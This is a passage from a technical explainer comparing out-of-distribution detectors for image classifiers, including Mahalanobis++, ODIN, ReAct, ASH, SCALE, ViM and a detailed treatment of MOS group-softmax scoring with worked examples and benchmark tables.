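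Length then interferes with the score. With SwinV2, images with short feature vectors had small Mahalanobis distances whether they were ID or OOD, so the detector accepted OOD images with short vectors. Detection improved when Müller and Hein lengthened the vectors of OOD images and got worse when they shortened them. Vector length also explains why, when Bitterwolf and colleagues tested a ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, the Mahalanobis detector accepted all their plain black images while MSP rejected them all. A uniform image activates the network only weakly and so produces a short vector.

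The repair, Mahalanobis++, divides every feature vector by its length before doing anything else:

$$\hat\phi(x) = \frac{\phi(x)}{\lVert \phi(x) \rVert_2}$$

Normalising the vector (3, 4), for example, gives (0.6, 0.8). The class means, the covariance matrix and the test images all use the normalised features, and the rest of the formula stays the same. The change requires no retraining and adds no settings to choose.

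Normalisation cut FPR95 on NINCO from 58.2% to 31.3% for SwinV2, matching the unmodified detector on the ViT. When Müller and Hein tested 44 ImageNet classifiers on five OOD sets, average FPR95 fell from 42.5% to 34.9%, with reductions for all but three classifiers. Two of the exceptions are ViTs from the same family as the one above, whose feature norms were already regular. ViM, the best of the detectors unrelated to Mahalanobis distance, averaged 41.9%. Normalisation also made the covariance matrix fit better. Müller and Hein measured how far the spread of individual classes departs from the shared one, and normalising cut this deviation from 0.26 to 0.12 for SwinV2 but left it at 0.05 for the ViT.

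The repair also helps on CIFAR-100. Müller and Hein's averages show FPR95 falling from 52.5% to 44.1%, a slightly larger drop than on ImageNet, although they write that the gains on CIFAR-100 are smaller. The original Mahalanobis detector's results also vary greatly between networks trained on the same 100 classes. With a ResNet-18, its FPR95 was 79.5%, hardly better than MSP's 80.6%. With a small ViT pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, it was 25.5%, compared with 52.2% for MSP.

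Mahalanobis++ still leads on newer, harder test images, but by a smaller margin. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) tested 21 post-hoc detectors on eight classifiers. Their 655 OOD images come from ImageNet-1K's own validation set, where annotators had wrongly given them one of the 1,000 labels. Mahalanobis++ or its relative version had the lowest FPR95 on six of the eight classifiers, but the lowest FPR95 for any detector on any classifier was still 64.4%.

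### ODIN's temperature and pixel step

ODIN moves every pixel value by a small fixed amount $\varepsilon$, in whichever direction makes the top class $\hat y$ more probable at temperature $T$:

$$\tilde x = x + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_x \log p_{\hat y}(x; T)\big)$$

The score is the top probability of the altered image $\tilde x$, again at temperature $T$.

Both settings depend on the dataset and the network. For a small step, the logarithm of the top probability rises by about $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the gradient's absolute values over all pixel values. A CIFAR image has 3,072 pixel values and a 224×224 image has 150,528. The sum can change with image size, but it doesn't grow 49-fold, because each pixel matters less in a larger image. An $\varepsilon$ that suits one classifier can therefore be too large or too small for another.

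The right temperature depends on the number of classes. In the previous section's invented example, the dog had five logits of 12 and the unknown image had one logit of 8. If all other logits are 0, a temperature of 2 is enough to score the dog above the unknown image with 1,000 classes, but no temperature is enough with ten. At high temperatures, the order depends on the largest logit minus the average. With ten classes, that difference is 6 for the dog (12 − 6) and 7.2 for the unknown image (8 − 0.8).

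Zhang and colleagues chose both of ODIN's settings for each dataset using held-out images. In their tests, ODIN had a higher far-OOD AUROC than MSP on three of the four datasets, including ImageNet-1K, where it led by 4.2 points. On CIFAR-10 it was 2.8 points behind. On near-OOD images, it was worse than MSP on all four datasets. Badly chosen settings can't fully explain these losses. For CIFAR-10, the held-out OOD images came from Tiny ImageNet, and other Tiny ImageNet classes made up part of the near-OOD test, yet ODIN still scored 5.2 points below MSP on that test.

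The pixel step may be the weak part. Temperature scaling without it beat MSP on near- and far-OOD images in all four datasets, though by at most 2.3 points.

### ReAct, ASH and SCALE

ReAct, ASH and SCALE change the features, pass them through the last layer to get new logits, and use the energy score of those logits. ReAct caps every activation at a fixed ceiling, chosen so that most activations of ID images stay below it. ASH sets each image's smallest activations, often 90% of the total, to zero. Its most widely used version, ASH-S, then multiplies the rest by $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the sum of all the original activations divided by the sum of those it kept. SCALE multiplies all the activations by the same kind of factor, without setting any to zero.

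In an invented example, an image has four activations, ReAct's ceiling is 4, and the other two detectors calculate $r$ from the upper half of the activations. Then $r$ is 16/13 and the factor is about 3.42.

| | Activation 1 | Activation 2 | Activation 3 | Activation 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| ReAct | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| ASH-S | 0 | 0 | 10.3 | 34.2 |
| SCALE | 3.4 | 6.8 | 10.3 | 34.2 |

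ReAct shrinks the largest activations, while ASH and SCALE amplify them, so they help under different conditions. ReAct helps if OOD images get much of their energy score from a few abnormally large activations. SCALE helps if it tends to multiply the activations of ID images by larger factors than those of OOD images. ASH depends on the same difference, but it also removes small activations, so it helps only if detection can do without them.

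On Zhang and colleagues' ImageNet ResNet-50, ReAct raises the plain energy score's far-OOD AUROC from 89.47% to 93.67%, and ASH raises it to 95.74%. On CIFAR-10, ReAct lowers it from 91.21% to 90.42%, and ASH lowers it to 78.49%. On CIFAR-100, each adds less than a percentage point.

The gains also disappear on many other ImageNet classifiers. Zhang and colleagues found that ASH and ReAct, their two best detectors on the ResNet-50, got much worse on a ViT and a Swin transformer. Across Müller and Hein's 44 classifiers, ASH averaged an FPR95 of 90.7%, compared with 53.0% for energy and 95% for random guessing. ReAct averaged 51.0%, slightly better than energy, but it did extremely badly on some networks, with 99.6% on a ResNet-101.

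A likely reason ASH fails is that some features are negative. In a ResNet they never are, so the smallest features are those near zero. But many newer networks, including ViTs and ConvNeXts, normalise their features just before the last layer, which makes some of them negative. Zeroing the lowest 90% then deletes strongly negative features along with weak ones, and the sums in $r$ no longer measure how much activation the detector has kept.

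The 2026 results of Rozumnyi and colleagues fit this account. ASH had a higher FPR95 than MSP on all eight of their classifiers, while SCALE, which doesn't zero anything, had a lower FPR95 than MSP on six. On a ViT, FPR95 was 95.7% with ASH, 78.3% with MSP and 70.8% with SCALE. But SCALE is not reliable either. On SwinV2, its FPR95 was 93.7% and its AUROC was 46.7%, which is below chance. On EVA02-L, a large transformer, its FPR95 was 2 points lower than MSP's, but its AUROC was also 10 points lower, which is worse.

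### Nearest neighbours and ViM

The nearest-neighbour detector normalises the features of every training image and stores them. A new image's score is minus the distance to its $k$-th closest stored vector. The detector doesn't assume Gaussian classes, but it works only if ID images lie closer to the training data than OOD images do. On CIFAR-10, whose classes have 5,000 training images each and differ clearly from one another, it works well for both near- and far-OOD images. ImageNet-1K has at most 1,300 images per class, and an unfamiliar animal may have features close to those of a similar known species. ImageNet-1K also takes more memory. At four bytes per number, CIFAR-10's 50,000 vectors from a ResNet-18 take up about 100 megabytes, while ImageNet-1K's 1.28 million vectors from a ResNet-50 take up over 10 gigabytes.

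ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, assumes that ID features vary mostly along a limited number of directions. It finds these directions in the training data and takes the part of an image's features that lies outside them, the residual $r(x)$. Its score ranks images in the same order as

$$S_{\text{ViM}}(x) = \log \sum_{i=1}^{C} e^{f_i(x)} - \alpha \lVert r(x) \rVert_2$$

which is the energy score minus a penalty for the residual. The constant $\alpha$ brings the residual to the same scale as the logits. On ImageNet-1K, ViM's far-OOD AUROC of 92.68% was 3 points higher than energy's, but its near-OOD AUROC of 72.08% was almost 4 points lower. The penalty helps with a surface pattern whose features point in unusual directions. An unknown animal probably varies along much the same directions as the known ones, so its residual says little.

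### Eleven methods on 26 classifiers

Bitterwolf and colleagues combined eleven methods, including MSP, with 26 ImageNet-1K classifiers. They worked out FPR95 separately for each of NINCO's 64 OOD classes and averaged the results. Two of the methods use the cosine of the angle between an image's features and the class means. "Cosine" takes the largest value, and "relative cosine" puts the values through a softmax first. Counting the classifiers on which each method had a lower average FPR95 than MSP gives this table:

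| Method | Better than MSP, out of 26 classifiers |
|---|---|
| Cosine | 23 |
| Relative cosine | 23 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 22 |
| ViM | 17 |
| MaxLogit | 16 |
| KL Matching | 16 |
| Mahalanobis | 15 |
| ReAct | 14 |
| Energy | 11 |
| Nearest neighbour | 10 |

Only the top three come close to a consistent improvement. The original Mahalanobis detector ranks in the lower half, yet it had the best result in the comparison, an FPR95 of 27.5% with a ViT on which MSP had 51.9%. With an EfficientNet, its FPR95 was 87.4%, while MSP had 63.2%. Testing only the ViT would have made the Mahalanobis detector look like the clear winner.

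Like Mahalanobis++, the cosine methods ignore the length of the feature vector. Their consistent results in 2023 fit Müller and Hein's later diagnosis that varying feature norms cause many of the failures. But ignoring length isn't enough, since the nearest-neighbour detector also uses normalised features and came last.

### Separating class count, resolution, architecture and training

CIFAR and ImageNet classifiers usually differ in all of these respects at once, but the four datasets of Zhang and colleagues make it possible to partly separate these differences. The rank correlation between two columns of their results is 1 if the eight detectors come in the same order in both, and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

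| Datasets compared | Classes | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 10 and 100 | 0.55 |
| CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200 | 100 and 200 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K | 200 and 1,000 | 0.86 |
| CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-1K | 10 and 1,000 | −0.10 |

The detectors' order changes little between ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K (correlation 0.86), although the number of classes grows fivefold and the network changes. It changes much more between CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200 (correlation 0.31), where the number of classes only doubles and both networks are ResNet-18s. CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200 also differ in their photographs, resolution and OOD test sets, and these differences seem to matter more than the class count. The correlations are rough because they cover only eight detectors, but the gap between them is large.

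The number of classes may still matter between 10 and 100. The CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 experiments use the same resolution, network, training schedule and four sources of far-OOD images, yet ASH goes from 12 points behind MSP on CIFAR-10 to 3 points ahead on CIFAR-100. However, CIFAR-100 also has a tenth as many training images per class, and the classifier's accuracy drops from 95% to 77%.

Bitterwolf and colleagues (2023) tested eleven methods on two versions of the same pre-trained ViT, with input resolutions of 224×224 and 384×384 pixels. Every method had a lower FPR95 at the higher resolution, and their order was the same, so resolution had no effect on rank in that range. This doesn't rule out an effect between 32×32 and 224×224, because that step is much larger and a photograph loses most of its fine detail at 32×32.

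Architecture has a clear effect on some detectors, as the failures of ASH on transformers show. But training can reverse the order without any change of architecture. Müller and Hein's 44 classifiers include two ResNet-50s for ImageNet-1K. One of them, with 78.7% accuracy, used supervised contrastive training, which pulls the features of images from the same class together and pushes different classes apart. The other has 80.9% accuracy. These are their average FPR95 values on the same five OOD sets:

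| Detector | ResNet-50, 80.9% accuracy | ResNet-50, contrastive training |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 72.0% | 54.0% |
| Energy | 95.9% | 47.3% |
| ReAct | 99.4% | 42.1% |
| ASH | 80.3% | 40.6% |
| Nearest neighbour | 67.8% | 47.0% |
| ViM | 53.1% | 72.0% |
| Mahalanobis | 49.5% | 95.5% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 52.0% | 44.5% |

Of the eight detectors, ASH ranks first and Mahalanobis last on the contrastive network, while Mahalanobis ranks first and ASH sixth on the other. The classes, architecture and OOD images are the same for both networks, so the difference must come from how the networks were trained.

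Even a change in data augmentation, the random alteration of training images, can favour one detector over another. When Zhang and colleagues used a ResNet-50 trained with AugMix, which blends differently distorted copies of each image, near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1K rose by 4.0 points with ASH but only 1.5 with MSP. On ImageNet-200, RegMixup, which adds blends of different images to the training data, raised near-OOD AUROC by 0.8 points with MSP but lowered it by 3.0 with ASH.

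## How MOS groups classes and scores an image

The detectors compared so far depend on patterns that training happened to leave in a classifier's features or logits. MOS (Minimum Others Score), which Huang and Li published in 2021 for classifiers with many classes, instead gives the classifier extra outputs to recognise images that don't belong. This requires retraining the classifier's last layer, so MOS isn't a post-hoc detector.

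MOS is based on the idea that it is easier to tell whether an image belongs to a broad group than whether it belongs to any of 1,000 classes. Huang and Li give the example of a classifier for 200 kinds of plants and 200 kinds of marine animals. A truck looks like neither a plant nor a marine animal, so two broad comparisons are enough to reject it. In their blog post, they draw each class as a cloud of points on a plane. A boundary that has to follow every cloud gets more complicated with each new class, but a boundary around several neighbouring clouds can stay simple.

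A detector has to tell whether a plant is one of the 200 species, which is harder than telling whether an image shows a plant. A plant species outside the 200 is OOD, but a detector that has only learned what plants look like will accept it.

### Group softmax and the "others" output

MOS divides the $C$ classes into $K$ groups $\mathcal{G}_1, \dots, \mathcal{G}_K$, with each class in exactly one group. Every group also gets an output called "others", which means "this image belongs to no class in this group". An ImageNet-1K classifier with eight groups therefore has 1,008 outputs. Each group has its own softmax:

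$$p_c^k(x) = \frac{e^{f_c^k(x)}}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{G}_k} e^{f_{c'}^k(x)}}$$

Here $f_c^k$ is the logit for output $c$ of group $k$, and the sum includes the group's "others" output. The probabilities add up to 1 within each group, so they add up to $K$ across all $K$ groups.

The design comes from object detection, where a model locates and names the objects in a picture. In *Overcoming Classifier Imbalance for Long-tail Object Detection with Balanced Group Softmax*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2020) worked with 1,230 categories, some with fewer than ten training examples and some with more than a thousand. They grouped categories by number of examples so that common categories would not suppress rare ones.

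With four groups and no "others" category, the mean average precision of Li and colleagues' model (a standard measure for object detection, where higher is better) fell from 20.98% to 17.82%. The probabilities in a group must add up to 1 even if none of its categories fits, so at least one category per group gets a high probability, and the model detects objects that aren't there. With "others" in each group, mean average precision rose to 23.74%. Li and colleagues ignored the "others" outputs at test time, except for one that separates objects from background, while Huang and Li based the OOD score on them.

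### Known images as outliers

An ordinary classifier needs one correct answer per training image, but MOS needs one for each group. If $y$ is the image's class, its label in group $k$ is

$$y^k = \begin{cases} y, & y \in \mathcal{G}_k \\ \text{others}, & y \notin \mathcal{G}_k \end{cases}$$

The loss for an image is the sum of the groups' cross-entropies, and training minimises the average over all $N$ images:

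$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_{y_n^k}^k(x_n)$$

With this rule, a photograph of a tractor is a training example of a non-animal for the animal group. If there are eight groups, each image is an example of its class in one group and an outlier in the other seven. MOS therefore needs no images from outside the training set to represent the unknown.

But all these outliers belong to known classes, so no training image has "others" as its correct label in every group at once, which is the result MOS should produce for an unknown image. The method works only if boundaries learned from known images also hold for unknown ones. This is plausible for a truck when the known classes are plants and marine animals, but less so for an unfamiliar animal if the animal group's outliers were all artefacts and plants.

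### Prediction and score

To classify an image, MOS leaves out the "others" outputs and picks the class with the highest probability within its own group:

$$\hat c(x) = \underset{c \neq \text{others}}{\arg\max}\; p_c^{k(c)}(x)$$

where $k(c)$ is the group that contains class $c$. To decide whether the image is ID at all, MOS looks for the group with the lowest "others" probability:

$$S_{\text{MOS}}(x) = -\min_{1 \le k \le K} p_{\text{others}}^k(x)$$

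The score lies between −1 and 0. An image that clearly fits one group scores close to 0, while an image that fits none scores close to −1. Huang and Li also use the name MOS for the probability without the minus sign, which can confuse readers. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* likewise describes MOS as higher for OOD images, but gives the formula with the minus sign, which makes it lower for them.

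### A worked example

Take nine ImageNet-1K classes in three groups: animals (beagle, whippet, zebra), vehicles (ambulance, moped, tractor) and fruit (banana, lemon, fig). With an "others" output in each group, the classifier has twelve outputs. Three training photographs would have these labels:

| Photograph | Animals | Vehicles | Fruit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beagle | beagle | others | others |
| Tractor | others | tractor | others |
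| Lemon | others | others | lemon |

Suppose that the trained network produces the following logits for a photograph of a beagle (all the figures are invented):

| Group | Class logits | "Others" logit | "Others" probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | beagle 5, whippet 4, zebra 0 | 1 | 0.013 |
| Vehicles | 0 for all three | 4 | 0.948 |
| Fruit | 0 for all three | 5 | 0.980 |

In the animal group, the exponentials are 148.4 for beagle, 54.6 for whippet, 1 for zebra and 2.7 for "others", which add up to 206.7. Beagle gets a probability of 0.72 and whippet 0.26. If this were a training image, its loss would be −log 0.72 for animals, −log 0.948 for vehicles and −log 0.980 for fruit, or 0.33 + 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.40. At test time, the classifier predicts beagle, and the score is −0.013.

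A photograph of a piano belongs to none of the nine classes. In the animal and fruit groups, every class has a logit of 0, while the logit for "others" is 4 for animals and 5 for fruit. In the vehicle group, the logits are 1 for tractor, 0 for the remaining two classes and 3 for "others".

Wolf is also not one of this classifier's classes, but a wolf looks like a dog. The wolf image gets the same vehicle and fruit logits as the beagle image. In the animal group, its logits are 4 for beagle, 2 for whippet, and 0 for zebra and "others".

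| Photograph | "Others", animals | "Others", vehicles | "Others", fruit | Predicted class | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beagle (known) | 0.013 | 0.948 | 0.980 | beagle, 0.72 | −0.013 |
| Piano (unknown) | 0.948 | 0.810 | 0.980 | tractor, 0.11 | −0.810 |
| Wolf (unknown) | 0.016 | 0.948 | 0.980 | beagle, 0.85 | −0.016 |

With a threshold of −0.5, the detector accepts the beagle and rejects the piano, but it also accepts the wolf and classifies it as a beagle. The wolf's "others" probabilities for vehicles and fruit are high, as they should be, but they don't affect the score because the animal group's is lower. Only a threshold between −0.016 and −0.013 would reject the wolf and keep the beagle, and it would also reject every known image that is even slightly less clear than this beagle.

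The mistake comes from the training labels. In the animal group, the only images labelled "others" were vehicles and fruit, so the network was not trained to raise that output for something with fur and four legs.

### What the score measures

MOS uses the minimum because a known image should get a high "others" probability in every group except its own. Averaging over the groups would reduce the effect of that one low probability. In the example, the average is 0.65 for the beagle and 0.91 for the piano, a difference of 0.27 (before rounding), while the minimums differ by 0.80. With more groups, the averages would be closer. A perfectly recognised image would average 7/8 with eight groups and 788/789 with 789.

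Subtracting a group's "others" probability from 1 gives the combined probability of its classes. It doesn't matter how the classes share that probability, so the whippet's 0.26 does the beagle no harm. With MSP, competition from similar classes lowers the score of known images. The log-odds that an image belongs to a group are

$$\log \frac{1 - p_{\text{others}}^k(x)}{p_{\text{others}}^k(x)} = \log \sum_{\substack{c \in \mathcal{G}_k \\ c \neq \text{others}}} e^{f_c^k(x)} \;-\; f_{\text{others}}^k(x)$$

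The first term on the right is the energy score of the group's own classes. MOS therefore ranks images by the largest value, over all groups, of this energy score minus the group's "others" logit. Plain energy measures only how high the class logits are, while MOS compares them with a logit the network has learned to raise for images from outside the group, so two images with the same class logits can get different MOS scores.

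The score and the predicted class can come from different groups. Suppose one group assigns 0.45 to each of two similar classes and 0.10 to "others", while another assigns 0.60 to a single class and 0.40 to "others". The predicted class is the one with 0.60, but the score used to decide whether to accept the image is −0.10, from the first group.

MOS has to put similar classes in the same group, or they will still compete. If beagle and whippet were in different groups, training would label every whippet as "others" in the beagle's group, and a beagle that looked like a whippet could get a high "others" probability in both groups.

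### Three ways to form the groups

Huang and Li tried grouping classes by meaning, by features and at random. To group them by meaning, they used eight superclasses from ImageNet's WordNet hierarchy. This method requires no computation, but it needs an existing class hierarchy.

The resulting groups are very uneven. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues counted 522 of the 1,000 classes under the WordNet concept "artifact" and 398 under "animal" (*How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, 2014). If the superclasses follow these counts, 80 classes remain for the other six groups. Only three are people, according to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021): groom, baseball player and scuba diver. The artifact group covers everything from musical instruments to vehicles, so its boundary may not be simple.

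Without a hierarchy, MOS can group classes by their features. Huang and Li pass the training images through a pre-trained network and average the features for each class, which gives 1,000 vectors. They then group these vectors with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. It starts with $K$ centres, assigns each vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. Because each class is represented by a single vector, all its images go into the same group.

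These groups reflect similarity in the network's features, which may differ from WordNet's groupings. For instance, a fish and a coral reef might share a group because they appear against the same blue background. This could help detection, since the boundary between groups lies in the same feature space.

Random assignment is mainly a control that shows how much the method's performance depends on sensible groups. It keeps the number of groups and the "others" outputs but doesn't group classes by similarity. With eight random groups, each would contain about 15 of ImageNet-1K's dog breeds, and photographs of the remaining hundred or so breeds would be "others" examples. Each group would then have to separate dogs from other dogs, which is about as hard as the original classification task. But these "others" examples are much closer to the group's own breeds than photographs of tractors would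 be, which could help it reject an unfamiliar breed.

### Training only the last layer

Huang and Li's main experiments use BiT-S-R101x1. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) introduced this family of models and describes them as standard ResNet-v2 networks with a different kind of normalisation. S means the network was trained on ImageNet-1K, and R101x1 means it has 101 layers at the normal width. The larger BiT-M was trained on ImageNet-21K, which would have been a problem here because its 20,000 additional classes probably include many of the "unknown" objects.

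Huang and Li keep this backbone frozen and train only a new last layer with the group outputs. They follow BiT's standard recipe, which uses stochastic gradient descent with batches of 512 images, a momentum of 0.9 and an initial learning rate of 0.003. The learning rate drops by a factor of ten after 30%, 60% and 90% of their 20,000 training steps.

Freezing the backbone also makes the groups independent during training. Each output has its own weights in the last layer, and each group's cross-entropy depends only on that group's outputs, so minimising the summed loss is the same as training $K$ separate classifiers on the same fixed features, each with its own classes and an "others" option. If the backbone were trainable, the groups would affect one another through the features, and the network could learn features that make the groups easier to separate. With a frozen backbone, MOS can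 only use distinctions that the original 1,000-class training produced.

MOS takes almost no more time than MSP to score an image. Nearly all the computation is in the backbone, which both methods run once per image. Eight groups add eight outputs to the last layer's 1,000, and the eight softmaxes together take 1,008 exponentials. Huang and Li measured 3.2 minutes for 60,000 images with MOS and 3.1 minutes with MSP, a difference of about a tenth of a millisecond per image.

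### How many groups?

A single group is useless because every training image belongs to it, so "others" is never the correct answer and the network learns only to keep that output low. With two groups, the network can learn when "others" is correct, but each group still contains hundreds of very different classes, and its boundary is barely simpler than the original one.

Smaller groups have simpler boundaries, and their outliers are more similar to their members. ImageNet-1K has classes for wolves, foxes and wild dogs as well as domestic dogs, and a large animal group would include them all. If domestic dogs have their own group, the wolves and foxes become "others" examples for it, and the network has to learn to distinguish domestic dogs from similar animals. An unfamiliar jackal-like animal is then more likely to fall outside the dog group, though the network might still place it in a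 group of wild canines.

The drawback is that an unknown image must get past every group, because a single low "others" probability is enough to accept it. Suppose that each group correctly rejects 99% of unknown images and that the groups make their mistakes independently. The share of unknown images that all $K$ groups reject is

$$0.99^K$$

For eight groups this is 92%. For 789 groups, the largest number that Huang and Li tried, it is 0.04%, so the detector would accept almost every unknown image. Getting back to 92% with 789 groups would require each group to reject 99.99% of unknown images, making one mistake in 10,000 instead of the one in 100 allowed with eight groups.

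In practice, the groups share the same features, so they tend to make mistakes on the same images. If their mistakes coincided completely, the detector would reject 99% of unknown images however many groups it had. The rejection rate would also vary by group, since a group with only a banana class should reject far more unknown images than a group with 398 animal classes. The threshold changes too, because each classifier gets its own. The calculation shows only that each group has to become much more reliable as the number of groups grows.

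Training makes this harder, because small groups have very few training images of their own classes. With equal numbers of images per class, a group of three classes has 332 "others" images for each image of its own. The network can then get a low loss in that group by predicting "others" almost every time, and MOS may reject known images from the group as a result. With 789 groups, at least 578 contain a single class, and each of these has 999 "others" images for each of its own. A group with one class and an "others" output is the same as the yes-or-no output in one-vs-rest training, which did worse than MSP when Roady and colleagues tried it on 500 ImageNet classes.

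Huang and Li suggest imbalance as a possible problem with large numbers of groups, but their loss counts every image in every group. Li and colleagues limited the "others" examples to eight for each example of a group's own categories, and skipped a group when a training batch contained none of its categories. Precision improved as they raised the ratio to eight, but using all the "others" examples in the remaining groups made results for rare categories considerably worse. In their tests, mean average precision was 25.31% with two groups, 25.96% with four and 24.85% with eight. They attribute the drop at eight to a lack of training examples in the smallest groups, a problem specific to their data, where some categories had fewer than ten. ImageNet-1K has at least 732 images for every class, so MOS should be able to use more groups before the smallest ones have too few examples.

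## How well grouping worked and what limits it

In 2021 Huang and Li tested MOS with all 1,000 ImageNet-1K classes as ID and four sets of OOD photographs:

- **iNaturalist:** 10,000 photographs of 110 plant species
- **SUN:** 10,000 photographs of 50 kinds of scene, nearly all outdoors, such as forests, icebergs and vineyards
- **Places:** 10,000 photographs of 50 kinds of scene from a different collection
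- **Textures:** all 5,640 images of a collection of surface patterns

The plants and scenes were chosen by hand to avoid the classes of ImageNet-1K, but Bitterwolf and colleagues later found ID objects in many of the Places and Textures images. SUN and Places are also nearly the same test, since 38 of the 50 Places categories appear under the same name in the SUN selection. An average over the four sets therefore counts landscapes twice.

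### The original results

These are the FPR95 values for MOS and three detectors that use an ordinary softmax classifier:

| Detector | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 63.69% | 79.98% | 81.44% | 82.73% | 76.96% |
| Energy | 64.91% | 65.33% | 73.02% | 80.87% | 71.03% |
| KL Matching | 27.36% | 67.52% | 72.61% | 49.70% | 54.30% |
| MOS | 9.28% | 40.63% | 49.54% | 60.43% | 39.97% |

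MOS accepted by far the fewest images of plants and landscapes. On Textures it lost to KL Matching by almost 11 points, and even the Mahalanobis detector, which had the paper's worst average, did better there with 52.23%. If SUN and Places count as one set, MOS's average lead over KL Matching shrinks from 14.3 points to 10.8, which is still large.

The comparison is fair in that all the methods started from the same pre-trained BiT network, and the ordinary classifier went through the same fine-tuning as the grouped one. Grouping hardly changed classification accuracy, which was 75.16% with groups and 75.20% without. MOS was about six times as fast as KL Matching and 45 times as fast as Mahalanobis.

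Huang and Li repeated the test with five BiT networks of different depths and widths, and MOS outperformed MSP with every one. However, all five are ResNets with the same pre-training data, so the results don't show how MOS would do with a transformer or a differently trained ResNet.

### Adding classes

MOS was designed to degrade less than MSP as the number of classes grows, and it did in Huang and Li's tests. When they went from 50 to 1,000 classes, with 700 training images per class, MSP's FPR95 on iNaturalist rose from 21.02% to 63.36%, while MOS's rose by only 4.76 points. The iNaturalist plant images are the easiest of the four test sets for MOS, so the gap is probably smaller on the other three.

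In the harder version, with a fixed total of 35,000 training images, MSP's FPR95 on Places rose by 73.57 points and MOS's by 38.73. Grouping roughly halved the increase, but it was still severe.

The number of groups may have grown with the number of classes. A random draw of 50 classes contains none of ImageNet-1K's three classes of people about 86% of the time, so some of the eight superclasses were probably empty in the smallest experiments. MOS would then have had fewer useful groups at 50 classes than at 1,000, which could make its curve look flatter than it would with a fixed number of groups.

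### What the groups contribute

Random groups show how much the "others" outputs achieve when the groups don't bring similar classes together. Huang and Li compared eight random groups with eight k-means clusters and the eight WordNet superclasses, and got these FPR95 values:

| Test set | MSP | Random groups | Clusters | Superclasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 63.69% | 47.47% | 41.13% | 9.28% |
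| SUN | 79.98% | 81.89% | 63.15% | 40.63% |
| Places | 81.44% | 78.47% | 66.33% | 49.54% |
| Textures | 82.73% | 65.25% | 64.61% | 60.43% |
| Average | 76.96% | 68.27% | 58.81% | 39.97% |

Random groups lowered the average by 8.7 points compared with MSP, and replacing them with superclasses lowered it by another 28.3 points. By this count, about a quarter of MOS's improvement over MSP comes from the extra "others" training and three quarters from grouping by superclass.

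How much of the improvement came from the superclasses depends on the test set. On SUN, random groups were slightly worse than MSP, so the whole improvement came from the superclasses. On Textures, random groups alone gave 17.5 of the 22.3 points of improvement.

MSP is also a weak baseline. Energy, which needs no retraining, averaged 71.03%, less than 3 points worse than random groups, and it beat them by 16.6 points on SUN. On average, therefore, the "others" outputs alone improve little on what a different post-hoc score could get from the ordinary classifier.

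With eight clusters in place of a taxonomy, MOS averaged 58.81%, 4.5 points worse than KL Matching, which needs neither groups nor retraining. The main MOS result therefore depends on having a good taxonomy.

Comparing random groups with superclasses only approximately separates the effect of "others" training from the effect of meaningful groups, for two reasons. First, the random groups had 125 classes each, while the superclasses range from a few classes to about half of ImageNet-1K. Random groups with the same sizes as the superclasses would show whether size matters. Second, random grouping lowered classification accuracy by almost a percentage point compared with the superclasses, whereas clustering lowered it by only 0.16 points.

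Huang and Li's ablations also don't test the superclasses without the "others" outputs. One could take an ordinary classifier, add up its probabilities within each superclass and use the largest total as the score. This would stop similar breeds from lowering a dog image's score, without any retraining. If this method came close to 39.97%, the taxonomy would account for most of the improvement and the "others" outputs for very little.

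### Do the test images suit the superclasses?

Huang and Li also merged the eight superclasses into fewer groups and split them into more. Each change moves only some of the classes, which makes it possible to see which test images benefit:

| Groups | Change from the row above | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (animals, plants and fungi in one group, everything else in the other) | 11.20% | 65.86% | 70.31% | 63.88% |
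| 3 | Geological formations, people and "misc" leave the artifact group | 15.78% | 40.08% | 49.74% | 60.64% |
| 6 | These three separate, and natural objects leave the artifact group | 16.16% | 40.28% | 49.53% | 60.27% |
| 8 | Animals, plants and fungi separate | 9.28% | 40.63% | 49.54% | 60.43% |
| 36 | Superclasses split into their branches | 23.73% | 47.53% | 52.51% | 45.55% |

Going from two groups to three cut FPR95 on the landscape datasets by 26 points for SUN and 21 for Places. Further splits, up to the eight superclasses, changed neither by more than half a point.

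The training labels may explain this. With two groups, lakesides and valleys are in the same group as artifacts, so that group's only "others" examples are animals, plants and fungi. With three groups, every lakeside photograph is an "others" example for the artifact group. An unknown forest or desert looks more like a lakeside than like a fox, so the three-group model is more likely to assign it to "others" in the artifact group.

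Similarly, going from six groups to eight, which separates plants from animals and fungi, cut FPR95 on iNaturalist from 16.16% to 9.28% and left the other three test sets almost unchanged. The iNaturalist test set consists of unknown plants, and with the new groups, known plants serve as "others" examples for the animal group.

Images in Textures, such as striped or cracked surfaces, don't closely resemble any of the eight superclasses. Textures is also the dataset where the superclasses improved least over random groups.

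These results suggest that the original test suits the eight superclasses unusually well. Three of the four OOD sets show plants or landscapes, and ImageNet's taxonomy has one superclass for plants and another for geological formations. This is an inference from the ablation, and Huang and Li did not set out to test it. It also doesn't fit every result, since detection on iNaturalist got worse by 4.6 points when the number of groups went from two to three, even though the living things stayed together.

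The test also leaves out the most difficult cases for MOS. Animals and artifacts make up 920 of ImageNet-1K's 1,000 classes, but none of the four sets consists of unknown animals or artifacts. The wolf in the previous section's example was such a case, and we can't tell from a 9.28% FPR95 on plants how often MOS would accept such cases.

### Too many groups

The average FPR95 for each number of groups shows how much the choice matters:

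| Groups | Taxonomy | Clusters | Random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52.81% | 53.11% | 66.40% |
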